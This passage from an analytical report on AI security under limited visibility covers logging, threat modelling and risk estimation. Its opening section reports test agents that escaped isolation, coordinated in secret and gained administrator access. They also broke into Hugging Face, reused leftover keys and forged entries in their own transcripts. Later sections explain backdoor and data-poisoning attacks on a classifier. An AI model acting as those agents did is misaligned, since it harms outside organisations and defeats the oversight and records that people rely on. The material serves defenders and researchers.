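| 27 June | Agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service | A security alert led staff to the messages, but they let the test continue |
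| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the service crash | Staff found the administrator access, shut the service down and began repairs |
| 8 July | After tests resumed, agents began exchanging messages again and got back online | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
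| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents, and they connected them to Hugging Face |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until 20 July. OpenAI found out when it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in.

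METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the scale of the hidden activity. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. There was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The counts are approximate, but a large error would not change the basic finding.

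Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had several warnings while the activity was going on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. Suspicious network activity is easy to explain away when it comes from an agent that is supposed to be hacking. The leaders who handled the July crash also didn't know how significant the messages were, even though another team had seen some in May. More telemetry alone would not have fixed this, because the company already had some of the important facts but had not brought them together for the right people.

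OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right for this attack, but OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's reasoning can mislead such a monitor.

The agents also interfered with their own records. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. Greenblatt (2026) adds that these small forgeries were easy-to-notice tests, and that the agents altered some logs but were not seen to alter the original store of transcripts. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on a log that an agent can edit. The services the agent uses should keep separate records that the agent has no permission to write to.

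### Privacy and the store of secrets

A drawback of fuller logging is that it gathers sensitive data in one place. A complete record of the hotel agent's work would include guests' emails, travel dates and perhaps card numbers. Employees' prompts might mention an illness or a dispute with a manager. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of this, along with any passwords the agent had used.

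Central systems for AI traffic do carry this risk. Red Canary suggests using LiteLLM to centralize a company's model access and keys, but attackers used this library to steal passwords and keys in March 2026. Leftover records can be dangerous even without an outside attacker. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable store and used it to regain administrator access.

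Restricting access solves part of the problem. The hotel chain could let two investigators open the full text of a run, require a reason each time, and log each access. Other security staff would see only the times, tools and accounts. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while limiting how much of the raw reasoning METR could publish, so transcripts can be inspected closely without being circulated widely. But access rules don't help much if an intruder takes over the system that enforces them.

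Keeping records for only a short time limits what a thief can take, but also what an investigator can find. In the Anthropic case, if the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident and the earliest of the July discoveries. A sensible compromise is to delete the text of emails and conversations within weeks but keep the model version, tool names, permissions and network destinations for a year or more. Those records would show that a supposedly sealed test had contacted an outside address, though they would not fully explain the incident.

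Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. Automatic tools can remove card numbers and passwords fairly well because these have recognisable formats, but they are less reliable with a sentence about somebody's health. They can also remove evidence. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in by comparing credentials, which it couldn't have done if they had been redacted. One solution is to replace each credential with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can compute. When another company reports a stolen credential, the investigator can compute its fingerprint and search for a match without storing the credential.

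The privacy objection is strongest for staff and customers, who may not know how much an AI tool records about them. The hotel chain could start by logging which AI services its staff send data to and how much they send, without recording the text. That would show a large upload of documents to a public chatbot but not what an employee had asked about an illness. The objection is much weaker for hacking tests. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to customer data, so the full transcripts should have contained little private information. They came to contain real organisations' data only because the models got out while nobody was watching.

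## Threat modelling when part of the pipeline is hidden

Anthropic and Irregular ran their hacking exercises for months on the false assumption that the machines had no internet connection. Threat modelling is a way to find such assumptions before anyone relies on them. A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do to a system and how.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the usual procedure. A team lists the assets that need protection, such as customer records, a training set or a model's weights. It draws a diagram of how data moves between the system's parts and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between areas that the team trusts to different degrees. The team then works through the diagram, imagines how somebody might abuse each part, and records every threat with a plan for dealing with it. Microsoft suggests setting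 aside at least two hours and expects the team to spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works and which uses of it to consider.

### STRIDE and ATLAS

Many teams use a checklist called STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026). Each letter stands for a kind of threat. The team takes each element of the diagram in turn and considers whether any of the six applies. For the hotel chain's chatbot and refund agent, the results might look like this:

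| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger poses as a guest to change a booking |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone edits the help pages that the chatbot searches |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A manager denies having ordered a €4,000 refund |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data | The chatbot reveals another guest's travel dates |
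| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | A flood of requests makes the chatbot unusable |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A guest's message gets the agent to approve a refund |

A team can use STRIDE without a particular attack in mind, but Microsoft warns that the checklist can miss important design flaws. Teams should also challenge their own assumptions, and Microsoft's examples include that open-source software contains no malicious code and that cloud services are trustworthy. Most companies that deploy AI make both of these assumptions and can't fully check them.

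ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at successive stages, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The tactics run from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to exfiltration (getting stolen data out) and impact. In August 2026, EC-Council, a company that certifies security specialists, counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures. These numbers change quickly because MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, and one project with industry partners added or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

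### Working from a known attack

ATLAS suits what Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call a top-down approach. The defender takes a known attack and looks, step by step, for a weakness in the product that would allow it. If every step is possible, the attack is in scope and the defender has to deal with it.

Mapping attacks to ATLAS works well for systems that researchers can inspect. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers depend on. Studies of running systems can also use ATLAS, but they cover only the stages that the researchers can observe. For example, *OllamaDrama* (2026) used ATLAS to classify attacks on decoy model servers and left out attacks on training.

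Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image classifier that screens out racist and extremist advertisements. An attacker wants to use a backdoor to get such an advertisement past the filter. The attacker plants a faint pattern, invisible to people, in some training images labelled "benign", so that the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign that an image is harmless. The attacker then adds the same pattern to an extremist advertisement and submits it.

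The first step could happen in at least four places. The attacker could publish a dataset that contains the pattern, break into the servers where the developer collects and stores images, tamper with the software that alters images just before training, or submit harmless-looking images to a system that gathers new data for retraining. A website that trained its own classifier could investigate all four. A website that downloaded its classifier can't tell whether the first step is possible, because other organisations control all of those places.

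An attack can also depend on weaknesses at several organisations. Smith and Ingram describe configuration mistakes in the automated build system of TensorFlow, a library for training models. These mistakes could have let an attacker publish malicious versions of the library. If the classifier's developer had installed one, it could have added the pattern to images as the developer's computers loaded them.

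The website's operators would have seen only the end of this chain, when they downloaded a classifier that passed its tests and somebody bought an advertisement. Neither event is a weakness, so a threat model covering only the website would contain nothing to investigate. A TensorFlow engineer might have found the first weakness but would have had no reason to connect it with extremist advertising.

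Top-down analysis is also slow to keep up to date. With 170 techniques and a dozen stages, a team would have up to 2,040 combinations to consider. Many would make no sense, but the team would still have to revisit the list of combinations whenever MITRE added a technique.

### Eight asset types and nine capabilities

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose starting from the assets. The defender works out what an attacker could do to each asset in the system, and then looks up which attacks this would allow. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks. The Intel team's contribution is a standard vocabulary for doing so, with eight types of asset:

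| Asset type | What it includes | In the advertisement filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Prompts, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool descriptions | Submitted advertisements |
| Outputs | Answers, error messages, requests to tools | "Benign" or "inappropriate" |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, sources, reasons | How sure the classifier is |
| Datasets | Data for training, validation or looking things up, with its labels | Labelled images |
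| Model parameters | Weights, the values computed during use, updates during training | The classifier's weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules and thresholds for judging the system | The highest acceptable error rate |
| Validation or monitoring results | Test scores, error analyses, signs of changing behaviour | A list of images it gets wrong |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model, data processing and training | The number of layers |

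Some of these matter mainly because they help an attacker reach something else. For example, a list of the classifier's mistakes would show an attacker which weaknesses to exploit.

Security engineers traditionally describe harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality (someone reads it), integrity (someone changes it) or availability (someone blocks access to it). The Intel team divides confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and leaves availability undivided.

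| Group | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Reading | Partially inspect | Read part of it |
| Reading | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its use, such as how long a calculation takes |
| Reading | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Writing | Make arbitrary changes | Change anything in it |
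| Writing | Make limited changes | Change part of it, or make only changes that a reviewer would not notice |
| Writing | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through another asset |
| Writing | Contribute | Add material without being able to read the rest |
| Blocking | Withhold | Stop others from using it |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition. Someone who publishes a poisoned web page can change what the model learns without ever seeing the rest of the training set or having an account on the developer's machines. A defender who thinks only about break-ins could easily miss this.

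Under the team's rules, some capabilities imply others. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a dataset can also read it, add to it and delete it. An attacker who can make limited changes can also read part of it and contribute to it. As a precaution, the rules include these weaker capabilities by default, so defenders have to rule them out rather than remember to add them.

A capability over part of an asset usually gives an attacker a weaker capability over the whole. Suppose a dataset combines images from two sources. An attacker can make only limited changes to the first source, because a human reviewer checks its images, and has no access to the second. The attacker's capability over the combined dataset is therefore "contribute". A capability can also carry over from one asset to another. For example, an attacker who can change the training data can influence the model trained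 on it.

### Matching attacks to capabilities

The full method has five steps:

1. Build a library of attacks. For each one, record which assets the attacker must reach and the weakest capability over each that would be enough.
2. Go through every stage that the defender can inspect. List the assets there, use ordinary security analysis to find weaknesses, and record the capability that each weakness would give an attacker.
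3. For every component from outside, record the capability that an attacker might already have gained over it, and justify that assumption.
4. Compare the combined list from steps 2 and 3 with the library. Sort the attacks into those that are in scope and those that are not, with the reasons.
5. Choose countermeasures.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the combined list the adversary footprint. The matching rule in step 4 is simple. Let R(t) be the requirements of attack t, each consisting of an asset a and a capability r, and let F be the footprint. Then

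t is in scope if, for every (a, r) in R(t), F contains some (a, c) where c is the same as r or implies it.

An attack is in scope only if each of its requirements matches a capability in the footprint, so a defender can put an attack out of scope by removing one capability it needs. Adding a capability can only bring more attacks into scope.

The four routes for planting the backdoor through the training data require different capabilities. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or breaks into storage makes limited changes, because somebody might look at the images. One who alters images just before training can make arbitrary changes, because developers rarely keep or review those versions. Submitting harmless-looking images for retraining requires only the ability to contribute. The library entry therefore lists the weakest capability, "contribute", for the training data, and the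 matching rule covers the other three routes because their stronger capabilities imply it. The entry also requires the ability to make limited changes to the classifier's inputs, so that the attacker can add the pattern to an advertisement.

The entry contains no details of any particular product, so different companies could share it. When somebody discovers a new attack, a company would add one entry and run the comparison again, without re-examining its own systems. The Intel team has written software to do the matching and is still building the library.

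### The advertisement filter

Suppose the website downloaded its classifier. It knows that anyone who can buy advertising space can submit an image with a faint pattern on it, so the second requirement is met. It has never seen the training images, so whether the first is met depends on what it assumes about them:

| Assumed capability over the training images | Does it include "contribute"? | Verdict on the backdoor |
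|---|---|---|
| No access | No | Out of scope |
| Contribute | Yes | In scope |
| Make arbitrary changes | Yes, by implication | In scope |

The classifier, its test results and the advertisements are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on something the website has never observed.

Two careful engineers could easily choose different rows. One might assume that outsiders had no access because the classifier's maker is a large company with well-protected servers, while the other might assume that outsiders could contribute because the maker collected its images from the public web. Both facts could be true, but the second engineer has the better argument because an attacker can publish images on the web without getting into the servers.

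The verdict is the same whether the attacker can "contribute" or "make arbitrary changes", though arbitrary changes would allow more powerful versions of the attack. If a website paid to show that nobody could have edited the maker's stored images, the backdoor would still be in scope. Better evidence is worth paying for only if it might change a verdict or what the website does about it.

The matching rule can also miss an attack if the library has no entry for it. A dishonest uploader can write a backdoor directly into the weights without touching the training data. If the library contained only the entry above, and the website assumed that outsiders could change the weights but not the training images, the rule would put this attack out of scope. The library would need a separate entry for backdoors written directly into the weights.

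Another weakness is that the basic algorithm pools the capabilities of every possible attacker. It would treat the backdoor as possible even if the person who could add training images and the person who could submit an advertisement were strangers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend recording capabilities separately for attackers with different levels of access, which solves this problem but takes more work.

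### Reputation as evidence

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that defenders can often justify a milder assumption than the worst case about components they did not make, even with limited visibility into them. They suggest basing the justification on records of the component's provenance, the producer's reputation, or facts about the component itself, such as wide use or attention from researchers.

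A producer's reputation is reasonable evidence about whether it would plant a backdoor itself. A large company has customers to lose and investigators could trace the model back to it, whereas an anonymous uploader may have only an account to lose. Reputation is much weaker evidence about whether outsiders have compromised the producer's releases. The malicious versions of LiteLLM came from the library's real account, and an honest developer can unknowingly train a model on poisoned documents from the web.

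Reputation can also attach to the wrong company. Anyone who trusted Composer 2 because Anysphere made it was relying on Moonshot AI as well.

Wide use reveals some problems in a model more reliably than others. If thousands of people run a model, somebody will probably notice that it crashes or gives poor answers, but they might all use it for years without entering an input that triggers a backdoor.

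This process doesn't produce quantities, although the Intel team describes it as quantifying assumptions. The capabilities are ordered labels, so a defender can say that "make arbitrary changes" is stronger than "contribute" but not how much stronger, or how likely an attacker is to have either. Averaging the labels would therefore be meaningless. Some capabilities also can't be ranked against each other. An attacker who can read a whole dataset can't necessarily change it, and under the team's rules one who can make limited changes can't necessarily read all of it.

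Very cautious assumptions cause a different problem. The capability "make arbitrary changes" implies every other capability except "monitor". If a defender assumed that attackers had it for all eight asset types, every attack in the library that didn't need "monitor" would be in scope, and the analysis would no longer help the defender decide what to work on first.

### Case studies and later tests

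Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to two systems, one of which is a chatbot that searches a company's documents before it answers. They conclude that the document store is strongly protected but that carefully worded prompts might get past the chatbot's filters, so they recommend concentrating on the filters. The advice is sensible, though an experienced security engineer might well have reached it with STRIDE.

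The other is an agent that writes and tests programs in the Rust language. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of the company's private packages, then words a request so that the agent adds the package by name without specifying the private source. The build tool then downloads the malicious package from the public index. Smith and Ingram describe a real attack of this kind from late 2022, in which a fake package called torchtriton stole data from people who installed test versions of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models.

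The Rust example shows how an attack can combine the agent's ability to edit files with its ability to run a build. But it's a poor test of the standard vocabulary, because it uses assets outside the eight types, such as "execution environment" and "Cargo credentials", and capabilities outside the nine, such as "execute". If the method's own examples need extra terms, other companies' analyses probably will too, which will make them harder to compare or share.

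The method is supposed to help when defenders can't see how a component was produced, but neither case study works through an assumption about such a component. The team also doesn't compare its results with those from STRIDE or ATLAS. A useful experiment would give several groups the same partly hidden system, assign each group one of the methods, and record how many planted weaknesses each group found and how many hours it took.

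No other researchers seem to have published a test of the method. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tested a different method that faces the same problem of missing evidence. They scored five open-source AI projects on up to 15 security controls, such as limits on access and lists of software components, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They used only the files in each project's public code repository, and gave a 0 to any relevant control they couldn't see there. They used these scores to calculate how feasible each of 54 ATLAS techniques would be, also from 0 to 3.

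Under the researchers' main rule, which let some controls make up for others, 19 of the 54 techniques received the highest feasibility score for KServe, a program for running models. Under a stricter rule, which treated every countermeasure as only as strong as its weakest control, all 54 techniques received the highest score for all five projects. Those scores did not change when the researchers hypothetically raised eight of the controls to full strength. The Intel method would have much the same problem if defenders assumed the worst about everything they could not see.

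Huang and colleagues also had a second person score two of the projects from the same files. The two scorers agreed exactly in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. They disagreed mostly when a document described a security practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. This was a small test, but the scorers had a written guide and a fixed list of files to check. People judging a producer's reputation would have much less guidance and evidence. In the advertisement example, a disagreement over "no access" or "contribute" reverses the verdict.

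All five projects initially scored 0 for threat modelling because the first scorer found no evidence of it in their public files. The projects may well have done some privately, so the missing evidence is hard to interpret.

### Putting the assumptions in writing

These criticisms carry less weight because defenders cannot avoid making assumptions. A company that downloads a classifier and never considers its training data has still assumed that the data is safe. *From Models to Services* (2026), a study of hosted models, notes that most research focused on models assumes the provider is honest. With the asset-centric method, the defender at least has to write the assumption down.

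Colleagues can challenge an assumption more easily when it is written as a specific claim with a reason. "We trust the classifier" gives a reviewer little to discuss. If the assumption is written as "outsiders could not add training images, because the maker is a large company", the reviewer can point out that the maker's size doesn't support the claim.

A company can also reuse an assumption, because the assumption concerns how the maker produced the classifier, not how the company uses it. If the website later used the same classifier to screen profile pictures, it could copy the assumption and reconsider only the consequences. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stress that the justification must still be current. For example, a note that relied on Anysphere's reputation would have needed revision as soon as Anysphere disclosed its use of Kimi.

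Producers could use the same vocabulary to describe their security without giving others access to their systems. For example, the classifier's maker might state that outsiders could contribute images but not change them after collection. Customers would still have to decide whether to believe the statement, but they could use it directly in their own analyses.

The website could also run the comparison more than once, much as Huang and colleagues recalculated their results under three different rules. If the backdoor is out of scope under "no access" and in scope under "contribute", the website should report both results and explain why they differ. Its managers would then know that they were accepting a risk based on an assumption, and what to ask the classifier's maker.

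They may also be able to protect the website without an answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking a model's output against a second model or another source of information. The defenders could run two classifiers and reject any advertisement that either one flags. An attacker would then need a pattern that fools both, but the defenders would also reject more harmless advertisements. This works best if the makers of the two classifiers used different training images, which the defenders may not be able to find out either.

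## Risk estimates when part of the pipeline is hidden

A threat model lists possible attacks. To decide how much to spend on preventing each one, a defender also needs to estimate its risk, usually as the chance of the attack multiplied by the harm it would do. If the hotel chain estimates a 2% chance that someone will compromise its refund agent this year, at a cost of €5 million, its expected loss is €100,000.

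When components are hidden, defenders lack much of the information they need to estimate the chance of a compromise and the harm it would cause. The chance depends on how often attackers compromise components of this kind, and defenders who can't inspect them have few cases to count. To revise that estimate after a year with no detected compromises, defenders need to know how many compromises their monitoring would have caught. The harm depends on how far a compromise spreads, and therefore on which other systems use the same component.

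### What the absence of alerts is worth

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker has compromised some part of the refund agent. Suppose also that monitoring, where it exists, detects 90% of compromises and never raises a false alarm.

Out of 10,000 such agents, 200 would be compromised. With monitoring everywhere, 180 of those would raise an alert and 20 would not. The 9,800 clean agents would also raise no alert, so 20 of the 9,820 agents with no alert would be compromised. If a chain had received no alert, its estimate could fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

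Now suppose that only 40% of possible compromises fall where monitoring exists. Overall detection is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so 72 of the 200 compromised agents raise an alert. The other 128 are among 9,928 silent ones, and the chance stays near 1.3%. In general,

P(compromised | no alert) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd),

where p is the chance before looking, c is the share of possible compromises that monitoring covers, and d is the detection rate within that share.

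The expected loss after a quiet year is about €10,000 with full coverage and €64,000 with 40% coverage. A chain that wrongly believed it had full coverage would underestimate its risk by a factor of about six. A better detector would barely help, because even perfect detection within the covered 40% leaves a 1.2% chance of an undetected compromise. Extending the imperfect detector to 60% of possible compromises would lower that chance to 0.9%.

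Coverage is also easy to overstate, because c is the share of likely compromises that would happen on monitored machines, not the share of machines monitored. Attackers who know where the monitoring is will try to avoid it. If defenders monitor 40% of the machines in the chain but only 10% of compromises would happen on those machines, a year without detections lowers the estimated chance of a compromise from 2% to 1.8%.

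False alarms barely change how likely an unflagged agent is to be clean, but they greatly reduce the share of alerts that are genuine. If full monitoring also flagged 5% of clean agents, it would raise 490 false alarms alongside the 180 real ones, and only 27% of alerts would be genuine.

### What incident databases leave out

The public record of AI incidents is the obvious place to look for a basis for the 2%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions, and 9,218 in the OECD's automated monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports.

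An incident has to pass through six stages to get into such a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the incidents were lost at each stage (again an illustrative figure), the database would contain one in 64.

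Incident databases miss some kinds of harm more than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to capture dramatic, obviously AI-related harm to English-speaking victims much more often than slow or diffuse harm elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Hidden compromises are especially likely to be missing from incident data. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that security flaws may go unreported because companies quietly fix them or never detect the attacker. A backdoor that nobody has noticed can't be reported at all. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined 713 generative-AI incidents in one database and found that 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026). Deepfakes are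 made to be seen, so this count is weak evidence of how common they are compared with poisoned models. Companies that only deploy AI barely appear in the data so far, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

Disclosure by a single company can also greatly change the count of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase seems to come from three reports that described many cases together, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The public learned more about these chatbots, but the higher count doesn't establish whether they became more dangerous.

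Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, which also requires the number of systems in use, and that number is rarely public. Incident databases are more useful as a lower bound, since the true number is unlikely to be below what they record.

Mandatory reporting would fill some of the gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But the reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them, and a developer can report only what it has noticed.

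### Twenty uncertain components

Without good data, a defender might say only that each component has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of being compromised. The uncertainty carries over to the whole system. If a system has n components that fail independently, each with chance p, then

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 components, the probability that at least one is compromised ranges from about 2%, where routine care is enough, to about 64%.

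The two extremes assume that all 20 components are equally safe or equally dangerous. If ten had a 0.1% risk and ten had a 5% risk, the combined risk would be 41%. Errors in separate estimates often cancel out like this, but a defender's errors about AI components tend to share a cause. A defender who doesn't know how often attackers poison public models could easily underestimate the risk of every public model in the system.

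### Failures that share a supplier

The formula also assumes that one compromise doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that all 20 components come from one supplier, and that a break-in there would compromise all of them. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the chance that at least one component is compromised falls from 64% to 5%, but an attacker who breaks in gets all 20.

Hidden dependencies are particularly bad for backups. If two classifiers each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%. If the 5% risk instead comes from a shared supplier whose compromise affects both, the chance that both are compromised is 5%. Before Anysphere disclosed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, a company using Composer 2 could have chosen Kimi as its backup and believed that the two models were unrelated.

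If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year, the long-run average is ten failures a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the number will be between 4 and 16 in roughly 96% of years. If they all come from one shared supplier, there will be none in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 companies will have a failure together. A defender who looked at the last decade of the shared-supplier case would most likely find no failures.

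The market for AI models is closer to the second case. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. These figures are rough because, according to the same report, nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same three developers.

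Trout and colleagues also give reasons why one fault might not affect everyone. Each developer runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. A backup protects well against an outage but much less against a hidden compromise, because a company switches only when it knows something is wrong.

### How insurers price what they cannot see

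Insurers usually estimate risk from records of past claims, but for AI they have few such records and little view of what their customers run. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and acknowledged that the answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data in most cases", according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers were often unsure whether a customer used AI at all.

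Hinton describes RAND's finding that insurers treat AI losses in three ways. Some exclude them, and standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. Others cover specified losses. The largest group has policies that neither explicitly exclude nor explicitly cover AI losses, so whether a claim succeeds may depend on wording that predates the technology.

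Insurance exclusions for AI seem to be spreading. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Insurers may not use every exclusion that regulators approve, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply the one it requested. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it benefits from concern about exclusions.

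Where insurers do offer cover, it tends to be for what they can inspect. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with a customer and pays if the model performs worse. AXA XL covers data poisoning for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. If the hotel chain moved to a hosted model, it would lose this cover as well as the ability to inspect the weights. It couldn't expect much compensation from the provider either. OpenAI's standard terms limit most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a chain that paid €100,000 a year and suffered a €5 million loss would usually bear at least €4.9 million itself.

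Shared suppliers worry insurers most because one failure can cause losses for many customers at once, and insurers normally rely on premiums from customers without losses to pay everyone else's claims. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that dependence on a few models was the clearest new problem. Their comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay. AXA XL names an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four likely kinds of loss but doesn't say which policy would cover it, as Hinton notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026). Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and colleagues recommend excluding failures of upstream model providers from coverage for now. Most insurers that cover AI limit payouts to tens of millions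 of dollars.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think these concerns will prove exaggerated. They argue that existing liability policies cover many AI losses, and that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to $16.6 billion a year in the United States. They may well be right about the growth, but CSIS points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that its insurers never acquired good tools for checking their customers' security. An insurer can make money by charging enough on average, without knowing which customers are safe. A defender therefore shouldn't treat an affordable premium as evidence that a particular AI system is secure.

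### Limiting the harm

A power company can't rule out AI risk based only on what it can see from its own control room. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure. They describe a "visibility gap": security research often assumes that defenders can inspect data, models and dependencies, but infrastructure operators frequently rely on vendor-controlled components. Keeping the service running also leaves operators little time for testing, and they see only part of how their own systems behave.

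Much of the review's advice is about limiting harm, which operators can do without knowing how likely a compromise is. For example, an electricity company may be unable to estimate the chance that an attacker will tamper with the documents its AI assistant consults, leading the assistant to recommend an unsafe switching operation. The company can still deny the assistant direct control of switches, require a person to approve its recommendations and keep a manual procedure ready. Thapa and colleagues also suggest judging defences by the time between the first unsafe behaviour and its containment, since an accurate alarm is little use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

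The hotel chain could do something similar by capping the refunds its agent can issue. If the cap cut the cost of a compromise from €5 million to €500,000, the expected loss at a 1.3% chance of compromise would be about €6,400. That is lower than the €10,000 expected loss with full monitoring and no cap.

The review synthesizes published work, so it doesn't show how many operators take these precautions or how well the precautions work. Its evidence is thinnest on how failures spread between systems, which only 23 sources covered, compared with 157 on new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. The researchers warn that these counts reflect how much each topic has been studied, not how often such events occur.

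### Assuming the worst and using ranges

When numbers are missing, a defender can assume the worst. The hotel chain would give every hidden component a 5% chance of compromise and plan accordingly. This is quick, and it gives suppliers a reason to disclose more, because a supplier that shows its risk to be 1% gets a better rating than one that discloses nothing. This approach makes sense when a failure would be intolerable and the precaution is cheap.

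As a general policy, assuming the worst is no more help in setting priorities than a threat model that assumes attackers can do anything. With 20 components at 5% each, the chain would be planning for a 64% chance of compromise in almost every system it owns. The 5% upper limit is also a guess, since the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for the middle of the range.

A range keeps more of what the defender knows than a single number does. Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for trends in AI harm that would also work here. The analyst gives a middle estimate m and an uncertainty factor u, and treats the true value as 95% likely to lie between m/u and m × u. For a range from 0.1% to 5%, m is about 0.7% and u is about 7. A computer then draws thousands of values from this distribution and repeats the calculation with each, so the result is also a range. If experts can't narrow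 a quantity to within a factor of 100, the method gives no estimate.

The distribution has a long upper tail, so its average is about 1.2%, compared with a median of 0.7%. Multiplying the harm by the median would understate the expected loss by roughly 40%.

For the rarest and largest events, even a range of probabilities may be mostly guesswork. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Because the event is specified in advance, insurers can study the harm without agreeing on how likely it is. An insurer would learn, for example, how many of its customers depend on the same model, but not what premium to charge.

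Ranges are usually the better choice, but managers can abuse them by quoting whichever end suits their budget. The chain can guard against this by working out what it would do at each end. If it would do the same thing whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, the uncertainty doesn't matter for that decision.

### When more visibility is worth its cost

Extra visibility, like better evidence for a threat model, is worth paying for only if it might change what the defender does, so the defender can calculate how much it is worth.

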